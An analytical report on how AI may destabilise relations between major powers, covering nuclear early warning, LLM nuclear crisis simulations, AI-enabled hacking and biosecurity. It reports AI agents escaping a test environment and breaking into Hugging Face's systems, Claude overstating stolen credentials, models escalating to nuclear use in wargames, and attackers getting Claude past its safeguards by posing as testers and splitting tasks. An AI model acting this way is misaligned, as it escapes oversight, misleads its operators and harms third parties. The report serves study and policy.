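Soldiers might behave differently from the public, so Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers only slightly more than half as often. They also took account of how well the adviser had been tested, switching 8.5% of the time after advice from a thoroughly tested one and 4.6% after advice from one still in testing. The public's rates were nearly the same,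 at 11.7% and 11.4%. In the easier rounds, where the answer could be checked by eye, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps people trust AI about as much as they should, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets' skill at the task could also explain their results. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52%, barely better than chance. People who are good at a task have less reason to change their minds, whoever is advising them. The cadets also took the survey three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar. And identifying an aircraft in a survey is very different from judging a nuclear alert, where a single mistake could be fatal and the officer has never seen a real attack.

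### Finding launchers and submarines

Mobile missile launchers and submarines protect a state's second-strike capability because they are hard to find. On land, AI could combine surveillance data quickly enough to follow launchers almost in real time. At sea, sensors placed in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines as they pass. The US Office of Naval Research has already tried to train software that tracks better than humans do, through the Task Force Ocean programme. If a state believed its rival could find and destroy its nuclear forces, it might feel it had to use them first.

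Horowitz is sceptical because an attacker who finds a launcher still has to send its position to an aircraft or missile battery and get a weapon there while the launcher keeps moving. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres per hour for half an hour could be anywhere within a circle of more than 1,200 square kilometres.

The attacker also has to destroy nearly all of the other side's launchers. Suppose it has a 95% chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Its chance of destroying all 50 is only about 8%, and two or three launchers survive on average. Even with a 99% chance against each, at least one launcher survives about 40% of the time. A government that expects several nuclear missiles in return has a strong reason not to attack.

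Oceans are harder still to search. A drone that follows a submarine has to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, but it has little room for batteries and communicates poorly under water. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known bottlenecks, but Horowitz thinks finding even these would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and miniaturisation as well as AI.

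These are good reasons for an attacker to hesitate, but they reassure the defender less, because it does not know how good the rival's tracking is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack, even if that fear were unjustified.

### When conventional war moves too fast

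Armed forces want AI partly because it lets them act before the enemy can respond. According to Kahn and colleagues, American commanders in the war against Iran reportedly received targeting information in minutes, when it used to take hours or days. A nuclear power facing such an opponent might fear losing a conventional war, or its leaders, before it could make a reasoned decision about using nuclear weapons.

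It could respond by preparing to launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land, or by authorizing commanders in advance to launch if the leadership is dead. Both would help guarantee retaliation, but someone like Petrov would have only minutes to catch a false alarm.

The Soviet Union developed a partial version of this, called Perimeter. According to most accounts, it would alert the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Specialists disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service, but the Soviet Union seriously considered such an arrangement long before modern AI.

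Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, add that fighting could begin without either government deciding to start it. Autonomous aircraft or submarines from two countries might react to each other in ways neither country expected, or software might automatically retaliate against a cyberattack. Escalating to nuclear war would still take several further steps, most of which humans control today.

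Horowitz replies that nuclear powers have always planned for conventional wars going badly, so even a rapid defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. Faster detection could also restore some of the time lost to faster weapons. His reply is weaker where the same command system controls both nuclear and conventional forces. An attacker trying only to disrupt the conventional war effort could accidentally damage nuclear systems, and the defender might mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack.

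### Nuclear weapons without a crew

Russia has shown the most interest in putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. In 2018, Vladimir Putin described Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a huge nuclear warhead. It is closer to a torpedo than a submarine and could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Horowitz notes that people dispute how close it is to deployment and even whether it exists. Russian sources have also speculated about uncrewed nuclear bombers. The United States decided against that option for its new B-21, and the general then in charge of American nuclear bombers said in 2016 that he liked having "the man in the loop".

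An uncrewed bomber that refuels in the air could stay up for weeks. But if its software misread a situation, nobody would be on board to notice and turn back.

A vehicle that rarely returns to base is harder to destroy on the ground, though, so it might make a country with few nuclear weapons feel safer and less inclined to strike first. Horowitz expects most governments to reject such vehicles if they would mean less control, but he admits that Russia is a large exception.

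### Horowitz's framework: hype, distrust and calibration

Horowitz thinks optimists and pessimists could both be right at different times. He compares how well people think a technology works with how well it actually works, and divides the technology's development into three stages.

Early hype leads people to think military AI works better than it does. Armed forces may then deploy it too early, and operators may stop looking for mistakes. He considers this period the most dangerous for strategic stability, because overconfidence encourages automation bias in early warning and may tempt leaders who think they can see everything to take risks in a crisis.

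Failures and disappointments then lead to a trust gap, in which people think the technology works worse than it does, even as it keeps improving. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles long after faster-firing ones had become reliable, which probably hurt their army's performance. A government with nuclear weapons might similarly reject software that would have recognised a false alarm.

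With enough experience, people's expectations come to match the software's performance, which Horowitz calls calibration. They then rely on it for what it does well and check it where it is weak. He doesn't think every technology passes neatly through these stages, and early accidents can set adoption back. Training can help individual users reach calibration sooner. He sees some value in a small trust gap, since an officer who slightly underrates a good warning system is more likely to question a false alarm.

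Officers will find it harder to calibrate their trust in AI with nuclear weapons than with rifles. They can learn from experience how often a warning system raises false alarms, but not how well it would recognise a real attack, because there have been no real nuclear attacks for it to detect. Exercises can only partly replace that experience.

In the framework, the danger from AI also depends on how fast the technology improves. If progress is very slow, armed forces will not adopt AI, and if it is very fast, they may get reliable systems before much goes wrong. The danger is greatest in between, when the software is good enough to arouse enthusiasm but still has serious flaws. The type of government also matters, since autocrats who distrust their soldiers have more reason to automate. A third factor is how prone complex systems are to accidents. Someone who thinks the world avoided accidental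 nuclear war mostly through luck will worry about any added complexity.

Horowitz gives the most weight to a state's confidence in its second-strike capability. A state that is sure it could retaliate after any attack gains little from risky automation, so it can keep slower systems that it understands. A state that fears losing its nuclear forces in the first hour may accept a less reliable system if it guarantees retaliation. He thinks this may partly explain why American officials have been so cautious, and why Russia, which sees itself as weaker in conventional forces, has been interested in uncrewed bombers and submarines. By the same logic, North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted than the United States to automate.

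If he is right, the four pathways can reinforce one another. Better American tracking would make a rival less confident that its missiles would survive, and the rival might respond by automating its warning or launch systems. The United States would then face a greater risk of accidental war, partly because its own tracking had improved.

But the argument rests mostly on theory and a handful of cases. Horowitz admits that the evidence is too limited to support even a weak empirical conclusion about AI's effect on nuclear stability. States have barely begun to use modern AI in their nuclear systems, and they keep most of what they do secret. Russia's behaviour fits his claim, but its autocracy could also explain that behaviour. A better test would be whether a state that became more vulnerable without changing its form of government then took more risks with AI.

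### What language models do in a simulated crisis

Most nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Even if they do, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could influence those decisions by analysing intelligence or suggesting options. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will mistake fluent text for considered judgement and defer to it. Researchers have therefore begun to test what these models recommend in a crisis.

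In an influential 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of invented countries. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all the models escalated at first to a statistically significant degree. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models occasionally took violent or nuclear action.

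In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) looked for the reasons behind such choices. He asked GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, to rate from 0 to 100 whether to start a military intervention, in 640 versions of five scenarios, each repeated 100 times. Strong domestic support raised the score by about 26 points, and a high chance of victory raised it by about 23. Heavy civilian casualties, international condemnation and other drawbacks lowered it by much less.

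*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the newest crisis game. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew it was an accident.

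Each model appeared 14 times, counting a game against itself as two appearances. The table shows how many times it reached or exceeded each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

No model made a concession, although eight of the available options were concessions. The most any model did to calm a crisis was return to the starting position. Deadlines also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so time pressure may not fully explain the difference.

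The two all-out wars in GPT-5.2's row are the closest the experiment came to an unintended war. According to Payne's main text, the model chose a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. In some footnotes, however, he describes the all-out wars as the model's own choice. Accidents are most dangerous when a player has already escalated so far that the next step up is catastrophe, as would also be true of human leaders.

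A much larger test, reported in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had less alarming results. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists, half of them about crises. The test varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats of nuclear force were far more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

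GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the contrast does not come only from the choice of models. Part of it comes from the number of turns in Payne's games, which averaged about 16. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, independently of the others, would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. That is still well below the rates in the table, although those also include games in which a model went straight to strategic threats. The rest of the gap probably comes from the game itself, in which the models faced an opponent who also escalated, and they lost if they held back.

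The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. Two staff officers who asked the same question a minute apart might therefore get quite different advice. Gemini gave the most consistent answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States, which may partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

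Such tests can show how a model responds to deadlines, wording or the country it advises, and whether it gives the same advice twice. An armed force should want to know this before it buys the model. But the tests cannot show how likely a real nuclear war is. No real leader has to choose from five options, and when Jensen and colleagues let the models reject all five in a small sample, the models did so in 12 of 64 crisis answers. A model in military service would have different instructions, documents and tools, and people would read its advice before acting on it. Neither study included human players for comparison. In an earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but that game had no nuclear options.

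No one has yet run a large experiment that combines the two kinds of research, in which trained officers face a crisis, some with a language model's advice and some without. Until someone does, the simulations are a reason to keep these models away from nuclear decisions, but only weak evidence that the models would cause a war.

### Could a race to superintelligence invite an attack?

A state might also start a war to stop its rival from developing a far more powerful AI. Rendall and colleagues consider this danger for superintelligence, AI much more capable than humans at nearly everything. Such a war would be deliberate, but it could be based on a mistake about what the rival was close to achieving.

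In this scenario, AI systems help build better AI systems, and progress suddenly accelerates. The first country to achieve this might gain a decisive advantage, perhaps by finding every enemy submarine or building a perfect missile defence. Its rival sees this coming and attacks while it still can, with cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. States have fought preventive wars because they feared a rival's growing power.

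Every step toward a preventive attack over superintelligence is uncertain. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes an attack less likely. They also do not think China is yet set on racing to build one. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Spies might steal the technology before it gave any country a lasting lead. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme, and the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons.

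A government considering an attack on a rival's AI programme has to weigh the risk of domination against the risk of nuclear war. Let *q* be the chance that the programme would bring the rival dominance, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *r* the chance that the attack would lead to nuclear war. If the government considers domination and nuclear war equally bad and ignores all other drawbacks, an attack makes sense only if *q* × *s* is greater than *r*. With *q* at 50% and *s* at 40%, it would have to believe that bombing a nuclear power's data centres carried less than a 20% risk of nuclear war.

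Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power taking that risk over activity that looks harmless. They think a nuclear power would be much more likely to take it if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. They note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could make an attack on data centres more tempting. The decision to attack depends on how much it would add to the risk of nuclear war. If China and the United States were already close to war over the island, an attack would seem to add less to that risk, and one that seemed absurd in peacetime might begin to look reasonable.

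## Does AI-enabled cyber conflict drive the major powers further apart?

Chinese and American intelligence services break into foreign networks, including each other's, even when there is no crisis over Taiwan. These break-ins have not yet led to war. AI now makes them faster and cheaper and lets more people carry them out. That could worsen the rivalry if governments mistake spying, crime or accidents for preparations to attack.

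### Why hacking creates a security dilemma

Buchanan (2017) argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that two states that mean each other no harm, but do not trust each other, will often find it prudent to break into each other's systems. Lawfare divides his argument into three steps. First, a state that wants to be able to attack a network in wartime must get inside it beforehand. Second, even a state that only wants to defend itself gains from being inside its rival's network, where it can see attacks coming. Third, both states therefore intrude whenever they can, and each treats the other's intrusions as a threat.

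The US National Security Agency (NSA) once gained access to computers that Chinese operators were using for their own break-ins. It learned who the past and future targets were, who was carrying out the operations and which tools they used, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma*. This helped the NSA protect American networks. But anyone in China who discovered the intrusion would have seen only American spies in a Chinese system. *Cybersecurity Dilemma* argues that governments are unlikely to see such intrusions as defensive, even when they are.

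Spying and preparing an attack look much the same from inside the victim's network, because a spy and a saboteur both need passwords, a map of the network and a hidden way back in. They differ in the last step, when the spy copies files and the saboteur destroys them or shuts something down. A victim who finds the intruder before that step has to judge the intruder's intent from what it already believed. If it thought one in ten such intruders was preparing an attack, the traces give it no reason to change that estimate. In a crisis it might start from one in two, so the same traces would look like the start of a war.

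Secrecy makes this worse. A state can display a missile and still use it later, but if it reveals how it gets into a rival's network, the rival will fix the vulnerability. Governments therefore have to guess at each other's cyber capabilities. They also have to guess who attacked them, because hackers work through other people's computers, often in third countries, and tracing them can take weeks.

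### What attackers already do with AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude, Anthropic's model, that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

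Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. At the upper end of both ranges, one operator could in principle run 24 break-ins at once, since four hours contain 24 ten-minute periods. The real number would be lower because Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so someone had to check its results. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

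These figures come from Claude's developer, Anthropic, which sees only what people do with Claude. Its report does not name the victims or present the evidence that the Chinese state was involved.

Anthropic could at least ban the accounts, but by late 2026 many attackers no longer depended on a single company. ARTEX, a free program that appeared in July 2026, was meant for penetration testing, in which organisations pay specialists to attack their systems. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused it, including Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group behind a large breach of American telephone companies in 2024.

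One group aligned with the Chinese state went from choosing its target to gaining administrator access in less than three hours. In one run, it made more than 151,000 failed sign-in attempts. In another case, an AI agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for passwords to stealing data, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

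ARTEX works with almost any language model, including open models with their safeguards removed, so no single model developer can see or stop what people do with it. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) reports that the original author withdrew the code in October, but copies are still circulating. One security company has counted more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that criminals with few resources were using the program for complex attacks. Microsoft stresses that ARTEX uses only familiar techniques, but it runs them faster, against more targets, and for people who might not have managed them alone.

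### How good are the newest models at hacking?

The best independent measurements come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of a cyber task by the time a human expert would need to complete it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task the leading models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase per year. Its previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every eight months, or slightly less than threefold per year. Two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. But only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, so AISI could not tell how well these models would do on longer ones.

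AISI also builds simulated company networks. Taking over the first, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Within weeks, a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10. Sceptics still accused Anthropic of exaggerating, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The simulated network did have weak security and nobody monitoring it.

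AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had done so. The table combines figures from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

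| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models' only objective was to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password, and AISI gave them no hints. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier networks.

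The test was also easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of Windows' protections for passwords, and there was no security team to respond. A faulty router setting let the models reach internal systems from the start, so the result is weak evidence of how well they can break in from outside. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports, and a larger budget or a human guide might well improve the models' results.

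OpenAI's own assessment supports the same conclusion. *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk, a step above "High". OpenAI was rating its own product, but AISI's later results make the rating more credible.

AISI's failed prediction may matter more to the rivalry than the result. The institute designed the network and often tests models before release, yet it misjudged what they would be able to do within the year. A foreign intelligence service has to make the same judgement about a rival's secret systems with far less information. It will probably prepare for the worst, like the planner guessing at a rival's drone software.

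### Attacks without a clear author

In November 2026 several Western governments were dealing with AI-assisted attacks. Canada found a breach in the system it uses to issue export permits. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools had enabled an attack on Britain's welfare and pensions department. The European Commission was recovering from an attack it had first detected on 22 October. Canada did not identify its attackers or link the incident to the other two, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026).

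Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* that hackers also allegedly used ARTEX against the CIA and two other American intelligence bodies. Chinese state groups use ARTEX, but so do criminals, and anyone can copy the program, so its use doesn't show that China was responsible. The list of known users is also hard to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine counts a group called Storm-3358 among the Chinese users, while Infobae describes it as financially motivated and operating from Cambodia. Both descriptions may be accurate, and neither establishes that Beijing gave the orders.

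Investigators used to treat an attack's sophistication as a sign that a state was behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that states carried out 80 of 100 sophisticated intrusions each year. An official who knew only that an attack was sophisticated could blame a state and be right 80% of the time. If AI let other attackers carry out ten times as many while the number from states stayed the same, states would be behind only 80 of 280, or 29%. An official who still blamed states on sophistication alone would often be wrong. An official who accounted for the change would hesitate to blame a state, which would make it easier for a guilty one to avoid being identified.

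Some intrusions have no human attacker. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents escaped from their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). OpenAI took about a week after the break-in to find out that its agents were probably responsible, according to its August 2026 incident report. Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered outside systems during tests.

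If the agents had entered a Chinese power company instead, investigators in Beijing would have found an American model exploiting previously unknown flaws. The American government would have truthfully denied involvement, but it might not have known for days who was responsible. Chinese officials would have had some reason to doubt the denial, because the American armed forces also use commercial models. The AI incident channel that the United States announced after its September 2026 summit with China could carry an explanation, but only after someone had worked out what happened.

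So far, no government is publicly known to have mistaken such an accident for an attack by another state. Both laboratories disclosed what had happened, but a laboratory that feared starting an international crisis might take longer to do so.

### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to war

Warnings that hacking will escalate predate AI agents by many years, and the record has mostly contradicted them. *Cyber Strategy* (2018), by Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness, compiles the publicly known cyber operations between rival states. Few of these operations forced the target to concede anything, and states that responded usually did so at a similar or lower level of severity. The data leave out operations that stayed secret, but this omission probably strengthens the finding, since a war that began with a cyberattack would be hard to keep secret.

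In a survey experiment that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider report in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack with the same consequences. Ordinary citizens do not decide whether to go to war, but voters may accept an elected leader's choice to hold back after a cyberattack.

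In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan explain the pattern by arguing that cyber operations usually do limited damage and that their secrecy lets both governments avoid a public confrontation. Retaliation is also hard to arrange quickly, because a state needs access to a suitable target before it can strike back. A state that has such access may prefer to keep it for spying.

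Hacking can even be a way out of a crisis. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off air strikes at the last moment, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

This research is strong evidence against the idea that more hacking leads directly to war. But nearly all of the evidence comes from a time when people carried out the operations by hand, so its relevance to AI-enabled conflict depends on which causes of restraint still apply.

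### Which of these restraints survive AI?

Limited damage is the factor that AI has changed least so far. Most of the known ARTEX campaigns targeted passwords, data and access. The models in Zero Energy could take control of a network, but AISI did not test whether they could cause physical damage. A government that lost a power grid for weeks, or control of a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, might react very differently from one that lost a permit website for three days.

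The delay before retaliation looks less likely to last. If a state needs months to prepare a response, tempers can cool and investigators can find out who was responsible. A model that can take over an unfamiliar network in 15 hours might let an angry leader strike back the next day, before the investigation is finished. It is still uncertain whether any model can do this against a real, defended target.

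Cyberattacks are also becoming harder to keep secret. The NCSC says that tools like ARTEX "trade stealth for speed", and the attacks of November 2026 forced governments to take public services offline. Leaders cannot quietly ignore an attack that stops people from using a government website, though they can still decline to name a culprit, as Canada did.

The reluctance that Kreps and Schneider found should persist as long as people choose the response, but it offers no protection if software retaliates on its own, a possibility that Erskine and Miller fear.

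Even if escalation stays rare, more operations mean more chances for it. If each operation independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a serious crisis, the chance of at least one such crisis in a year would be about 5% with 50 operations and about 39% with 500. This probably exaggerates the effect of AI, because many of the additional operations would be small thefts that no government would fight over. But the total risk would still rise unless the average risk per operation fell as fast as the number of operations grew.

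The first public reactions to the attacks of November 2026 fit the older research. Canada restored its permit system three days after discovering the breach, and Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda when Britain takes over its presidency. If Washington concludes that a Chinese state group was behind the alleged attacks on American intelligence agencies, its response will be better evidence than Canada's of how the major powers react.

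### Does AI help the defenders more?

The same models can find weaknesses for defenders to fix. According to AISI, security teams have reported significant advances in doing this. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Its investigators had earlier used Claude to analyse data from the 2025 espionage campaign. Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in arguing that defenders need them, but the argument may still be right.

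Current AI attacks are also easy to notice. ARTEX sends bursts of varied requests and moves between stages of an attack faster than a person could, which leaves obvious traces in a network's logs. Zero Energy had no security team to notice such traces. The NCSC warns, however, that future tools may be built for stealth.

Defenders' biggest problem is time. Suppose an organisation needs five days to install a security update and attackers need seven to work out how to exploit the flaw, which leaves the organisation two days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day and the organisation's to three, the organisation is exposed for two days even though it now installs updates faster. That is why Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. Installing an update can also mean shutting down a service that people rely on, which is why Canada warned that some public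 websites might go offline.

AI's effect on rivalry depends on how states defend themselves. Repairing one's own network threatens nobody, like putting bars on the windows in Jervis's example, but breaking into a rival's network to learn its plans is more like building a navy, which can threaten others. AI that finds software flaws can help with both. An agency that discovers a flaw in widely used software can tell the manufacturer or keep it for its own attacks, and its rival cannot see which it has chosen. According to a scholars' roundtable published by ISSF, the security dilemma is most dangerous when technology seems to favour the attacker. If AI made repairs cheap and fast enough, states would have less need to hack each other for protection.

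### A new argument for staying ahead

American officials already cite AI-enabled hacking as a reason to compete. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Booz Allen, a defence contractor that stands to gain from cyber spending, wants the United States to build "cyber overmatch". Chinese officials could read both statements as a reason to improve their own offensive tools.

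It is much harder to show that hacking has changed policy. Four days before Bessent spoke, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad. But the United States had restricted chip sales to China for years before ARTEX existed, and it would probably want the lead in AI even without any hacking.

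The attacks have not stopped the two governments from dealing with each other either. In the same interview, Bessent called a new understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military AI one of the main achievements of the president's trip to Asia. There is a fairly strong case that AI-enabled hacking adds to mistrust, because the attacks are real and officials cite them. The case that it makes war more likely is weaker, and depends mostly on what would happen if a major power found an intruder in its military networks during a crisis and had only hours to determine the intruder's purpose.

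## How does AI in biology add to rivalry between states?

A government would have trouble telling a foreign vaccine laboratory from the early stages of a weapons programme, because both would have to keep samples of a dangerous virus and study how it makes people ill. This would be at least as hard as telling whether a hacker in its networks is a spy or a saboteur, which is already difficult.

### A ban without inspectors

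The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members, which include the United States, China and Russia, from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It allows research on dangerous microbes for protection and other peaceful purposes, so whether a collection of samples is legal depends on why a state keeps it. *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026 by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, warns that using a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's intent.

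The Convention also has no formal system for checking whether members comply. The ban on chemical weapons has inspectors who visit factories, but members of the biological convention only send each other yearly declarations about their laboratories. No international body checks these declarations, and many members send none. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the major powers can veto an investigation. Negotiators began work on a legally binding protocol in the 1990s. The talks stopped in 2001, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), after the United States rejected the draft.

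These gaps produce a biological security dilemma. Suppose a state builds high-security laboratories and stockpiles vaccines against a rare disease. The vaccines would protect its people in an outbreak or an attack, but they would also protect its soldiers if it used the disease as a weapon. A rival cannot rule out a planned attack, especially since the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the Convention. The rival may respond with more defensive research of its own, which looks just as suspicious to the first state.

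Suspicion can also spread to biology from other areas. NTI applies Jervis's work on how leaders misread each other, which holds that they tend to assume the worst and carry distrust from one dispute into the next. If the United States shut China out of its most advanced AI, China might begin to doubt American intentions in biology too, even without new evidence about American laboratories. This is a prediction from theory, and nobody has documented a case yet.

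### What AI changes

Biological design tools are models that are trained on genetic sequences or protein structures and propose new ones. In 2025, researchers in California used such a tool to design viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of roughly 300 designs worked. Viruses like these might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. CBW Events reports that the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opening talks on the Convention in August 2026, cited AI-designed viruses as a sign of new security challenges as well as medical opportunities.

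General-purpose language models also add to rivalry because they can explain a method, help plan an experiment or suggest why it failed. This help matters most to people who lack training, so governments worry that the models will let more people do work that once required a specialist.

AI also moves part of the research from laboratories, which need space and supplies, to computers. Pentagon specialists, for example, are analysing billions of possible changes to antibodies to prepare for new forms of coronavirus, according to UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. The purpose is defensive, but a Chinese analyst who heard of the project would have to take that on trust, because predicting how antibodies and a virus interact could also interest an attacker.

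The United States may also have become worse at judging what other states are doing. About 30 biosecurity specialists worked in the White House at the end of Joe Biden's presidency. By August 2026 they had been replaced by a small group that included a part-time employee of a research organisation and a junior researcher without access to classified information, UNN reports. Other agencies still employ experts, but a president with fewer specialists in the White House is more likely to overlook a dangerous programme or mistake a harmless one for a threat.

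### Where cyber and biological risks meet

Cyberbiosecurity is the protection of biological data, laboratories and production from attacks on the computers they depend on. Genetic data is one concern because, unlike a password, it cannot be changed after it is stolen. In 2023, a hacker exploited reused passwords to obtain information on 6.9 million customers of the ancestry company 23andMe, and offered lists of people with Chinese or Jewish ancestry for sale. Large collections of genetic data are also useful for training biological AI models, so a state that loses them may be helping a rival's research.

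Such collections feed a more extreme fear, of a weapon that would harm one ethnic group and spare others. Many scientists doubt it could work because human populations overlap so much genetically. But the fear can affect relations between states even if the weapon is impossible. In 2017, Vladimir Putin complained that foreigners were collecting biological samples from Russia's different ethnic groups.

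Automated laboratories are also exposed to cyberattack, because software controls the machines that run their experiments. An intruder could steal results, corrupt them or stop the work. In 2017, malware that Russia's military had aimed at Ukraine spread around the world and disrupted production at the drug company Merck, which had to borrow doses of one of its own vaccines from an American government stockpile. The attackers used no AI and probably did not intend to disrupt vaccine supplies. If the same thing happened during an epidemic, a country that ran short of vaccine might not believe the disruption was an accident.

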